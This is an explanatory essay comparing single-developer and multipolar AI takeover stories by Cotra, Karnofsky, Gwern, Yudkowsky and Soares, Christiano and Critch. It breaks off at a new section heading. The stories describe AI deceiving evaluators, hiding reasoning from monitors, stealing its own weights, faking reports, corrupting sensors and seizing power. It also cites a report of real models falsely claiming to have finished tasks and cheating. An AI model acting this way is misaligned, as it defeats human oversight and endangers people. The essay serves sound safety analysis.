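# What single-developer AI takeover stories leave out: rival developers, governments, many AI systems and gradual failure

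## The single-developer stories and what they assume

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that people do not want make the most consequential decisions about the future. Nobody has seen one, so writers who take the possibility seriously tend to explain it with a story. Several influential accounts from 2022 and 2023 are single-developer stories, in which one company trains one model, the model seizes power, and everyone else is in the background or absent. Between 2019 and 2021, other writers told multipolar failure stories, in which catastrophe comes from many AI systems, firms or states acting on each other, with no single culprit. Critics of the single-developer form argue that it hides rival developers, governments, the interaction of many AI systems and slow structural failure.

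Two terms, alignment and takeoff, come up in all of these stories. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developer or user intends. A misaligned system may be skilled enough to understand its instructions perfectly and still pursue something else. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. In a 2025 book review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander described two ways this might go. In one, many competing AIs improve gradually over several years. In the other, a single AI turns dangerous all at once.

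Alexander's contrast combines the speed of takeoff with the distribution of power. A world is unipolar if one actor or system holds power, and multipolar if several of comparable strength do. A fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome easier to picture, because a developer a few months ahead might then have far stronger systems than anyone else. But a slow takeoff could also end with one actor or system holding power, and a fast one could happen in several places at once.

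### How Magma loses control of Alex

The most detailed of the stories is in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. She uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in scientific and technological research.

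In the story, a company called Magma wants a model that can do research and development on its own. It trains a neural network, Alex, to work at a computer as a human scientist would. For simplicity, Cotra has Alex take in an image of the screen and output keystrokes. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video, and then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. Reinforcement learning then adjusts Alex towards behaviour that earns a higher numerical score, called the reward. The tasks range from mathematical puzzles and games to writing software and giving business advice. Some rewards are automatic, such as the score in a game, but human judgement is central, so Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT. AI companies were already using each of its ingredients in 2022. Alex differs from the models of that year in network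 size, data quality and task difficulty.

Magma also tries to make Alex safe. Its evaluators give low rewards for lying or breaking the law. When researchers find a bad behaviour, they build training examples that give Alex a chance to repeat it, penalise Alex if it does, and check the result on held-out examples. This works in the sense that no test the researchers can devise still shows Alex misbehaving. Cotra calls this behavioural safety.

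By this time Alex knows a good deal about its own position, which Cotra calls situational awareness. It can learn this from its training, in which people grade its work and many tasks involve building machine learning models much like itself. Magma also has reason to tell Alex what it is, because an assistant that knows its situation is more useful. Cotra compares Alex to a junior lawyer who knows that how much they drink with colleagues after work will affect their chances of becoming a partner.

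The problem starts with the evaluators' mistakes. When they hold a false belief and Alex knows better, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would do better to keep quiet about it. In a subtler case, Alex might make a supply chain more efficient day to day, which evaluators notice, but less resilient to rare shortages, which they do not. Cotra calls the general strategy "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the people who give the rewards and knowingly disregarding what they intend whenever that conflicts with looking good.

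In her account, more careful evaluators change how Alex plays the game but don't stop it from playing, because Alex then gains by finding those evaluators' weaknesses. Simply being honest would bring as much reward as playing the game only if the training data contained no situation in which Alex could see an advantage in deceit. None of this does much damage inside the laboratory. Students and employees behave similarly towards the people who assess them.

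Magma then deploys Alex, running hundreds of thousands or millions of copies at once. It can do this because training a large model takes so much computing power that the same chips can later run a great many copies. The copies design chips, write software, earn money for Magma and do machine learning research. All of this leads to more copies or more capable ones, which do still more research. Before long the data centre holds what Cotra calls a "virtual civilization", more advanced than the human one in science and technology. Magma's staff are like someone from the year 1700 trying to follow a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

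Here the habits that served Alex in the laboratory lead it towards seizing control of its rewards. As long as people control them, Alex cannot always get the maximum. Copies that held the data centre by force could record any reward they liked. They could also take hostage the people who enter the numbers, or show their supervisors fake records of a data centre running normally. Cotra stresses that training would have generalised well in this case, since Alex would be doing in a new setting what it learned to do in the old one.

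The plot also does not depend on Alex caring about reward. Alex might have picked up some other mixture of motives, and for that case Cotra compares Magma to a company trying to rule an advanced alien species, deciding which of the aliens continue to exist and altering the minds of the rest. The aliens could better achieve most goals they might have by ending that arrangement. If some copies of Alex act too soon and Magma catches them, it penalises the attempt. Training then favours patience, because Alex gets the most reward by attempting nothing that people could later detect and punish. The last step is an uprising or a coup, and Cotra mentions several forms it might take without committing to one.

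### Assumptions and simplifications

Cotra's claim is conditional. She argues that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold, and she gives each of them a name:

- "Racing forward": AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- "HFDT scales far": applying the same training method to larger models and harder tasks is enough to produce systems that advance science on their own, with no change of basic strategy.
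- "Naive safety effort": companies work seriously on everyday safety but are not especially alert to takeover, and take only the most basic and obvious steps against it.

She thinks the second is plausible enough to examine closely. She adopts the first and third as a starting point for discussion, without asserting that they are true. She adds, though, that racing could eventually make both accurate by putting the least cautious developers ahead.

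Cotra separately lists four simplifications. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run, without building on earlier models. The laboratory phase is cleanly separated from deployment. The world Alex enters looks much like the world of 2022, with no great speed-up in research or economic growth beforehand. Finally, Alex is a general-purpose scientist, whereas a more realistic account might have several models, each built for a different kind of research. Her list therefore includes the use of a single model but not the use of a single company, which is part of the story's basic premise.

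Cotra often imagines her takeover story happening in the late 2020s, with decades of innovation taking place within months. In 2022, she thought progress would probably be slower, with more division of labour between models and with companies training and deploying systems continuously over many years. She told the simpler story partly because it made her argument easier to explain. She also told it because she saw a more than 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and thought that if it came that soon, it was more likely to arrive roughly as the story describes.

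Competition explains why Magma does not stop in Cotra's essay, but no competitor acts in the plot. In explaining the racing assumption, Cotra says that if enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to push ahead and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. In a footnote, she considers a world that already contains several models almost as intelligent as Alex. Magma might use those models to help supervise Alex, and she calls this the most important possible exception to her view that the argument carries over to more realistic settings. Another footnote says that if Magma shuts Alex down and holds back indefinitely, someone else will probably deploy a similar and possibly more dangerous system, unless Magma's lead is very long.

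### Rivals and governments in three related accounts

A month later, Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager, used the same fictional company, Magma, in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022). The piece is a nearcast, his word for strategic analysis that assumes transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. It describes Magma's situation but not how events turn out. Magma believes it can build transformative AI within a year, has a lead of between six months and two years, and must decide what to do with it. Karnofsky writes that he follows the leading company alone "purely for convenience", since he would say largely the same things about others.

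Rivals are nevertheless central to Magma's problem. Karnofsky describes Magma as caught between "action risk" and "inaction risk". If it deploys its systems, they may turn out to be misaligned and disempower humanity. If it holds back, a less careful developer may deploy something as bad or worse. Its main goal is therefore to lower the odds of a catastrophe caused by others without causing one itself. Karnofsky lists ways reasonably safe AI could help. It could find and patch security holes that a misaligned system would exploit, and help design monitoring schemes that expose risky behaviour without revealing trade secrets. It could also speed up alignment research, and Magma could share the results with its competitors.

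Governments enter the story at this point as Magma's partners. Magma might supply them with tools for detecting dangerous AI, or help a government or an international body enforce rules against deploying it, an idea that Karnofsky says "brings many concerns of its own". He also drops the assumption of a single model. A central part of his advice is that Magma should use a variety of AI systems with different capabilities and incentives, including some trained to catch others in deception. He considers the risk of misaligned AI serious but not inevitable. Although rivals are important to his reasoning, he doesn't name any particular rival or give one a model or a decision to make.

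*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, in which events move much faster. A researcher at a company named MoogleBook starts a routine experiment, HQU, and goes out to the bars. The researcher has a paper to revise and keeps the run under 50,000 petaflop-days of computation, the threshold above which the "Taipei Entente" reporting rules would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. During the night, HQU forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, begins to suspect that it *is* Clippy, and works out that seizing control of its own computers would bring far more reward than anything in its training.

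Clippy copies itself out through a badly coded website. It exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency, spends several hundred million dollars on computing power, and uses a bug in the Linux operating system to get into about a billion devices. Security experts who start to investigate come under attack on social media. After about a week, Clippy has trained a successor that equals the best human minds at almost everything. The section headed "1 Month" ends with the launch of the world's remaining nuclear missiles.

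MoogleBook has no commercial rival with a comparable model in this story. A research group that has found something relevant to HQU's sudden leap turns out to be MoogleBook's own European division. The closest to a second developer is a national laboratory with a model called LevAIthan, which used perhaps a hundred times as much computation as HQU's run. Its builders made it safe by splitting it into many weak sub-models that exchange messages people can read, which also makes it slow. LevAIthan detects the anomalies in markets and social media and eventually tells its overseers to press the emergency button. The managers on duty lack the authority to press it, so they start a second run to rule out a false alarm. Hijacked drones destroy the machine before it can do more.

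Governments also fail, as the laboratory did. HQU is too small to meet the reporting threshold. When the better-organised parts of the internet shut down, the shutdown mostly removes companies that obey the law, and some of the quarantined states call it an act of war and try to break through. Gwern's story includes regulation, a state laboratory and even a safety-minded AI, but all of them fail within days.

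The later example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The middle part of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, follows a model named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Sable works on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when the book appeared. Its reasoning drifts into an internal language that Galvanic's monitoring does not recognise, and Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its constraints. It has no internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on that night's successful reasoning, so it repeats the thoughts it wants later versions to have.

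The trick works, and once Galvanic sells access to Sable, copies running on corporate networks begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. On the book's website, under *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return before this theft, when the company carries on despite the warning signs. Sable next breaks into Galvanic and replaces Sable-mini, the version meant for the public, with one of its own design.

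Competing developers matter more to this plot than to Cotra's or Gwern's. About five months later, they are Sable's chief worry. It corrupts their training runs, stirs up scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing. It can't reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. Since one of these laboratories could produce a rival AI, Sable looks for ways to weaken human control without damaging the infrastructure it still needs. It chooses an engineered virus that gives people several kinds of cancer. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the world has turned over its computing power to Sable-mini to search for cures. Robots replace the missing workers. Three years after the first overnight run, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without altering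 its goals. It becomes superintelligent soon afterwards, and humanity does not survive.

So the rivals supply a motive and a list of targets. None of them deploys an AI that opposes Sable, and SuperSummary mentions no government that tries to stop it before the virus is loose. Outside the story, careless competitors are a large part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* they argue that even if three responsible companies refuse to build a superintelligence, a fourth will build it anyway. They present the story's ending as a prediction and its details as illustration. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that Sable could plausibly have jumped to superintelligence almost at once.

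### Four meanings of "single"

Calling these stories "single" conflates at least four numbers: the developers, the models they have trained, the copies of those models that are running, and the centres of power that result. A centre of power here means an actor, or a group acting as one, that can pursue its own aims against the others.

Counting every running copy of an AI can give a far larger number than counting models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a future with one to five AI companies, each running a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs. The total would be several million copies, perhaps more than ten million. Kokotajlo still speaks of "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything, because he counts all the copies of a model as one mind.

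Cotra's story treats the four factors very unevenly. It has one developer and one trained model, but at deployment there are as many copies of that model as a city has people, and the number then grows. Counting them all as one model is also slightly imprecise, since she allows copies to specialise through further training once they are at work.

| Account | Developers | Trained models | Running copies | Centres of power at the end |
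| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | Magma; others only as a source of pressure | Alex | Hundreds of thousands or millions at first, then more | One, the copies of Alex |
| Karnofsky | Magma, with unnamed rivals behind it | Several, some set to check others | No figure | Left open |
| Gwern | MoogleBook and a national laboratory | HQU and its descendants; LevAIthan | About a billion infected devices, later 1,000 copies of the successor | One, Clippy |
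| Yudkowsky and Soares | Galvanic, rival companies, military laboratories | Sable, Sable-mini and specialised versions; rivals' models | Many, in companies and in public use | One, Sable |

It is hard to say even whether Sable is one AI or many. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own retelling, quotes the book's description of the overnight run as "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories" than like 200,000 people in conversation. AI in Context's video version replaces this unified mind with many separate copies, which is closer to how current language models run, but keeps the takeover. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a collection of AIs could have filled Sable's role.

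In the three accounts that end in takeover, many copies can become one centre of power only if something holds them together, and the accounts differ on what that is. Gwern's Clippies exchange updates and take direction from larger versions of themselves. Sable gives its successors a disposition to cooperate during the first night, and a central copy later coordinates the rest. Cotra describes no such mechanism, but her copies have the same training and are under the same human control, and she treats them as sharing an interest in ending that control.

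## The multipolar failure stories of 2019 to 2021

The main multipolar failure stories appeared between March 2019 and April 2021, before any of the four accounts above. In most of them, control passes to many separate systems that different companies build for different purposes. These stories therefore have to explain why people would keep handing work to such systems for years while the danger grew, rather than what holds a million copies of one AI together.

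### Christiano's whimper and bang

The earliest of these stories is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), written while he was working on alignment at OpenAI. He meant it to correct the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought failure would probably not look like that. He made an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI would not have time to spread through society and the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory. Cotra's story of Magma, three years later, is close to that exception.

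Part I of his story is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was good. Christiano also notes that it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for any goal that someone can score.

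People use measurable proxies for what they care about, and these work until AI systems find some other way to satisfy them. Companies use profit to measure how well they serve customers, and eventually they profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police systems required to reduce complaints start suppressing them. Investors who want to put their growing wealth to good use end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have.

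People notice some of this and respond with better proxies and ad hoc rules. But as the systems become more complicated, correcting them becomes too hard for human reasoning alone. People then give that job to machines as well, which learn by trial and error to hit a measurable target of their own. Eventually any large attempt at reform runs into millions of systems pursuing simple goals that the reform would obstruct.

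In the failure Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", he does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his story, people do get richer for a while. Many vaguely sense that something is wrong, and there may be large populist movements for reform, but without much direction. A state that seriously restrains AI falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals disagree in good faith about whether the aims of the AI systems are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human values end up as one force among many, and not a particularly strong one.

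Part II, "going out with a bang", is about systems that seek influence. Christiano uses "influence" broadly, and in the comments under his post he gave control of the military as a central example. Training tries out a vast number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation well enough will also score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence.

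He says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, but few match what its trainers intend. On the other hand, training makes small changes to policies that already do well, so a system might arrive at roughly the right goal before it was capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. This only partly reassures him, because if a system became that capable while still slightly misunderstanding the intended goal, seeking a little more influence would raise its score as effectively as understanding the goal better.

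Such systems would be hard to weed out. If people give more responsibility to the ones that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Anyone trying to suppress these systems has to understand more than they do. Once the systems can outthink people, suppression has to be automated, and the machines that do it may also start seeking influence.

At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation disappears with the money or a law enforcement system starts defending itself against people who want to decommission it. The general danger is well known, but nobody can say how large it is. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would have prompted a stronger response.

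Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seekers have more to gain from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the trigger to be something like a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance pushes others into conditions their training never covered, and frightened people add to the damage. This might look like an ordinary industrial accident at the time, but it leaves behind powerful systems that people probably can't get rid of. He also imagines a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and the machines ignore it.

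Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out a gap in the cascade in the comments. The systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. He wrote that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that a coordinated plan might be unnecessary, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time without strong commitments to each other. To Ngo, a joint grab for power seemed difficult if each system was about as powerful as a company, but fairly easy if each was as powerful as a country.

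A Vox article had presented Part I as a future in which people become irrelevant but are otherwise unharmed. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected that the wording invited this reading, even though machines that control all the useful armies can dispossess humanity by force. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II and that Part I was misleading about time. Part I covers the last period in which people could still have acted, which might seem brief to an onlooker, and he thought a robot takeover might follow about a year later. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

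Daniel Filan (2021) later asked Christiano, for the podcast AXRP, why people could not simply take the work back. Christiano compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee, except that there might be ten of them for every human. He said that people may have nothing else nearly as efficient to delegate to, so giving up AI becomes a hard coordination problem. And by the time people are sure that things are going badly, AI systems may control the machinery that people would have used to replace those systems. He expected AI to be running most of the militaries that mattered by then, unless people were very careful. By default, he still pictured a quiet failure, in which a very rich person keeps giving instructions, finds that nothing ever comes of them and can't work out whom to hold responsible. If people pushed back hard, he thought, the result would look more like violent conflict.

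### Critch's Production Web

Christiano's 2019 explanation includes competition, but he doesn't describe any particular companies. In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch made competition between companies the main subject of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Some take years and others months, but he asks readers not to dwell on the speed because he wants them to notice a kind of process the stories share.

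Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the route, but different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. A robust agent-agnostic process is a group process with both properties, so it tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going.

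In the first version of the Production Web, which Critch labels 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into management software that studies a firm's cash flow and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly. The software replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives, and firms that do not use it much begin to fall behind.

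The most automated firms start trading with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers join them, using robots that can build almost anything. Together they can keep producing without input from companies outside the group. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous severance pay.

Each company roughly tries to maximise production in its own industry, but its real objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that was trained for good business results in the software's early days. Goods become very cheap. The companies make deals too quickly for human-run banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Lawyers have trouble making a case against the companies, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very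 well. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. Production gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until nobody can survive.

Critch then tells two more versions that change who does what but, like the first, end in extinction. In version 1b, the original software is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs first and the management software comes later. In version 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend money on and why. But certain countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or lose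 importance. Some people ask officials to shut the whole thing down, but governments can't find a way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, the incentive to build or deploy a risky system because others will if you do not. He describes this pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that replaces them, and a bank that is too slow for its customers can automate or lose them. It therefore makes little difference whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and an observer could predict that machines will replace people without predicting the order. For the same reason, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve very little.

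Critch allows that someone could also describe the result as the combined effect of many agents, none of them chiefly responsible. Someone who sees it that way might try to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction, while someone who looks at the process might try to reduce competitive pressure through arrangements that reward cooperation. Critch considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary. Christiano disagreed with him about how much of the failure competition explains.

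The weakest part of the Production Web is probably its view of markets. One LessWrong reviewer, who asks everyone they mentor to study the post, objects that Critch depicts a large part of the economy as always making the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers sometimes revolt. Another reviewer called the post a distraction, arguing that the biggest problems do come from agents. The three versions of the story also converge because Critch wrote them that way, so they clarify the idea of an agent-agnostic process but are not evidence that real competition is so unforgiving.

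### Flash wars and flash economies

In Critch's faster stories, people have less time to object. In the flash war, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each system automatically retaliates with full force. In the other, human officers read the system's output and have public orders to retaliate with full force. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone.

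It is fair to call the war an accident, since a more reliable detection system would make it less likely. But the malfunction is fatal only because both countries rely on threats of annihilation to deter each other. Critch links this to structural risk, which comes from the situation actors are in, such as rivalry or distrust, and not from one actor's accident or malice. Putting a human in the loop does not help if the human has orders to do what the machine would have done. A slower war would give peacemakers more of a chance, but Critch thinks it could still be fatal if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier robots to target the other's citizens.

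The flash economy is a faster version of the Production Web. A company called CoinMart invents a digital currency and, to get people to use it, releases free bargaining software that lets developers build decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. In this story, a DAO is an automated organisation that looks for profitable deals, emails the people concerned and takes a cut. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict the stock market and other human institutions extremely well, and one is running anonymous news sites. These sites soon begin leaking true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, almost every major company is dealing with them.

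In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market starts building free solar-powered homes. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, who work with robots and complete 10,000 houses a day. By the end of the year, robots have replaced the carpenters and are building 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might object to falling prices get free cars and yachts. Some officials are worried, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing so much good. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, sending armed drones to visit some of the leaders.

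Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until its resources run out. One DAO gets ahead of the other two. To avoid a conflict, the three agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own against the others. People die out for the same reasons as before.

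This ending is still multipolar, but the balance between the three DAOs does not help humanity, because none of them has any use for humans. Critch does not rule out a single AI covering the planet in the same way, but he thinks factories like these are more likely with several competitors, since competition favours whoever produces fastest.

### Christiano's story of repeated repairs

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), which he had written a few months earlier. A system is outer misaligned if the objective its developers train it on fails to capture what they want, and inner misaligned if it learns a different objective from the one it was trained on. In Christiano's story, the systems learn more or less exactly what people reward, which is for things to look good.

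In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these.

The story begins with a boom in which AI runs factories and warehouses, designs robots and decides which companies to finance. US military planners no longer know what a war would look like, but their first concern is that the boom goes as fast in the US as in China, because a few years' delay could make the country irrelevant. Before long, people can't tell whether a factory design is good by examining it, so they judge by results: whether the products are popular, whether the account balance goes up and whether the cities survive in war games.

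Some of the results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, the defending drones find a way to corrupt the messages coming out of a city so that all seems well, and they let the enemy take the city.

People repair each of these faults, and the repairs work. They penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light, correct the accounts after a bad audit and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and watch each camera with a hundred others. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious, even a year later. When untraceable drones that can steal and kidnap become possible, new surveillance and bookkeeping rules make someone answerable for every attack. Nobody really understands the rules, but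 people can see that they are safe.

But each repair trains the systems to make sure nobody reports trouble. For a long time the easiest way to do that is to prevent trouble. Meanwhile the systems are building the sensors, running the communications and enforcing the rules. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, and at first the watchdogs can explain why a threat is real. Later the explanations become too difficult to follow. People stop listening, because a watchdog that learns to find frightening stories will always find some.

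At one stage, everything could still be shut down. But a country that stopped alone would be accepting military irrelevance, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China didn't stop too. People also have beautiful new homes, excellent products and AI tutors, and they are healthier and happier by any measure they can think of.

Finally the machinery for detecting problems breaks down, and no report shows it. The AI systems put security flaws into sensors, disrupt communications and destroy some sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centres and replace the training data with pictures of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts are not especially surprised, because they can't point to a single event they should have prevented.

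Cotra's Alex seizes control of its rewards for much the same reason, but from one company's data centre. Christiano's systems work for many companies and for armed forces, and rivalry between the United States and China affects the plot throughout.

Christiano lists several ways the story could go differently. Getting from a slightly strange world to the end could take 3 to 30 years. He wrote the story with about three in mind, which felt a bit fast to him. He would find a much slower version far less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problem. He also doubts that society would be this unified. He can imagine AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere much earlier, while the institutions that should correct them fall apart. He says little about alignment research, although he expects a huge amount of it in such a world, much of it done with AI's help.

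Some evidence now supports the early part of this story. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a researcher describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, hard tasks. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and left out or played down what was missing. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. Other AI systems reviewing the work sometimes believed the models' write-ups, occasionally even when told to look for that exact form of cheating. This resembles the factory and its auditors. The researcher cites both Christiano's story and Cotra's as descriptions of where a stronger form of this behaviour could lead.

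This evidence comes mostly from one researcher's experience with unusually demanding tasks and models that have since been superseded. The researcher doubts that the models were pursuing a coherent plan or sabotaging anything, and gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty. They thought something similar would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to check. So the evidence supports Christiano's premise that training can favour looking good over being good, but it does not show whether a long series of repairs would eventually fail all at once.

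### Clarke and Martin's comparison

In September 2021, ten months before Cotra published her takeover story, *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compared seven earlier ones. Clarke and Martin wrote that they had been confused for some time about how the stories related to each other. They compared them on whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one AI system or many take over, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Some of the seven also featured in a survey of AI safety and governance researchers that year. A second post, nine days later, covered what each story assumes about the world.

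| Scenario | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Slow | Many | Inner |
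| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

In the "brain in a box" story, which many readers remember from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one AI becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world otherwise much like today's. In Kokotajlo's soft takeoff story, AI spreads gradually until one project gets far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. The story of a single AI taking over was familiar well before 2022, and by 2021 it was one type among several. However, the table counts AI systems rather than developers, and Cotra's story is hard to place in it because Alex has many copies.

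Clarke and Martin think the slow stories with outer misalignment differ in degree. They picture the training objective as a window through which an AI system sees the world and tries to make it look good. In Part I of Christiano's 2019 story, the window is wide and killing people would be hard to hide, and they put the chance that the systems would leave some humans alone at perhaps 50%. In his 2021 story, the window is narrower and what it shows is easier to fake. In the Production Web, it shows little except output, and they consider extinction the only likely result.

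A cruder objective should also cause more accidents along the way, because the systems have less reason to avoid them. Anyone telling such a story then has to give people stronger reasons for carrying on despite the additional warnings.

The main finding, in the second post, is that a slow story needs strong competitive pressure but can assume less capable AI than a fast one. In a fast story, capability jumps so suddenly that nobody has time to stop the AI. In a slow story, years go by, accidents may happen and people attempt repairs, so competitive pressure has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems. The AI can be less capable because it doesn't have to seize power from almost nothing, as a brain in a box does. The Production Web, for example, already owns factories before anyone tries to resist it.

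It is uncertain whether the pressure could be that strong, and there are historical precedents on both sides. Governments did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have helped. Ngo had argued that an unprecedented danger ought to produce unprecedented support for preventing it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a more pessimistic comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Emissions were still a problem decades later, partly because the people who profit from them do not suffer most of the harm. AI seems more likely to follow the climate precedent if the profits come early, the damage comes late and most of it falls on other people.

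Clarke and Martin also considered how well repairs work, which they call the "hackability" of alignment. If repairs always work, there is no catastrophe. If they never work, a series of worsening accidents will probably frighten people into slowing down. The danger is greatest in between, where repairs work on weaker systems, people become confident and hand over more control, and the same methods then fail on stronger systems. Christiano's 2021 story follows this course, which is why the fairly competent society in it does not save itself.

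They produced some new stories by changing such assumptions. In one, extreme competition and bad decisions lead to so many AI disasters that a fairly modest system can take over what is left. In another, countries automate their defences with systems that faithfully pursue their operators' goals but misjudge each other and commit themselves in advance to ruinous wars.

By this standard, Cotra's story draws on both kinds of explanation. It unfolds as quickly as a fast story, but it also relies on her racing assumption, the same pressure that is central to Critch's and Christiano's stories.

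## The charge against the single-developer story and its authors' answer

Critics make two opposing complaints about single-developer stories. Structural critics think these stories make the danger look too easy to remove. They fear that competition between firms or states could ruin humanity even after every developer has learned to align its AI. Pluralist critics think the stories exaggerate the danger by mostly leaving out the rivals of similar strength that a misaligned AI would have to beat.

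People who accept the structural complaint will usually want less competition between AI developers. People who accept the pluralist one may want more.

### Competition as a missing cause

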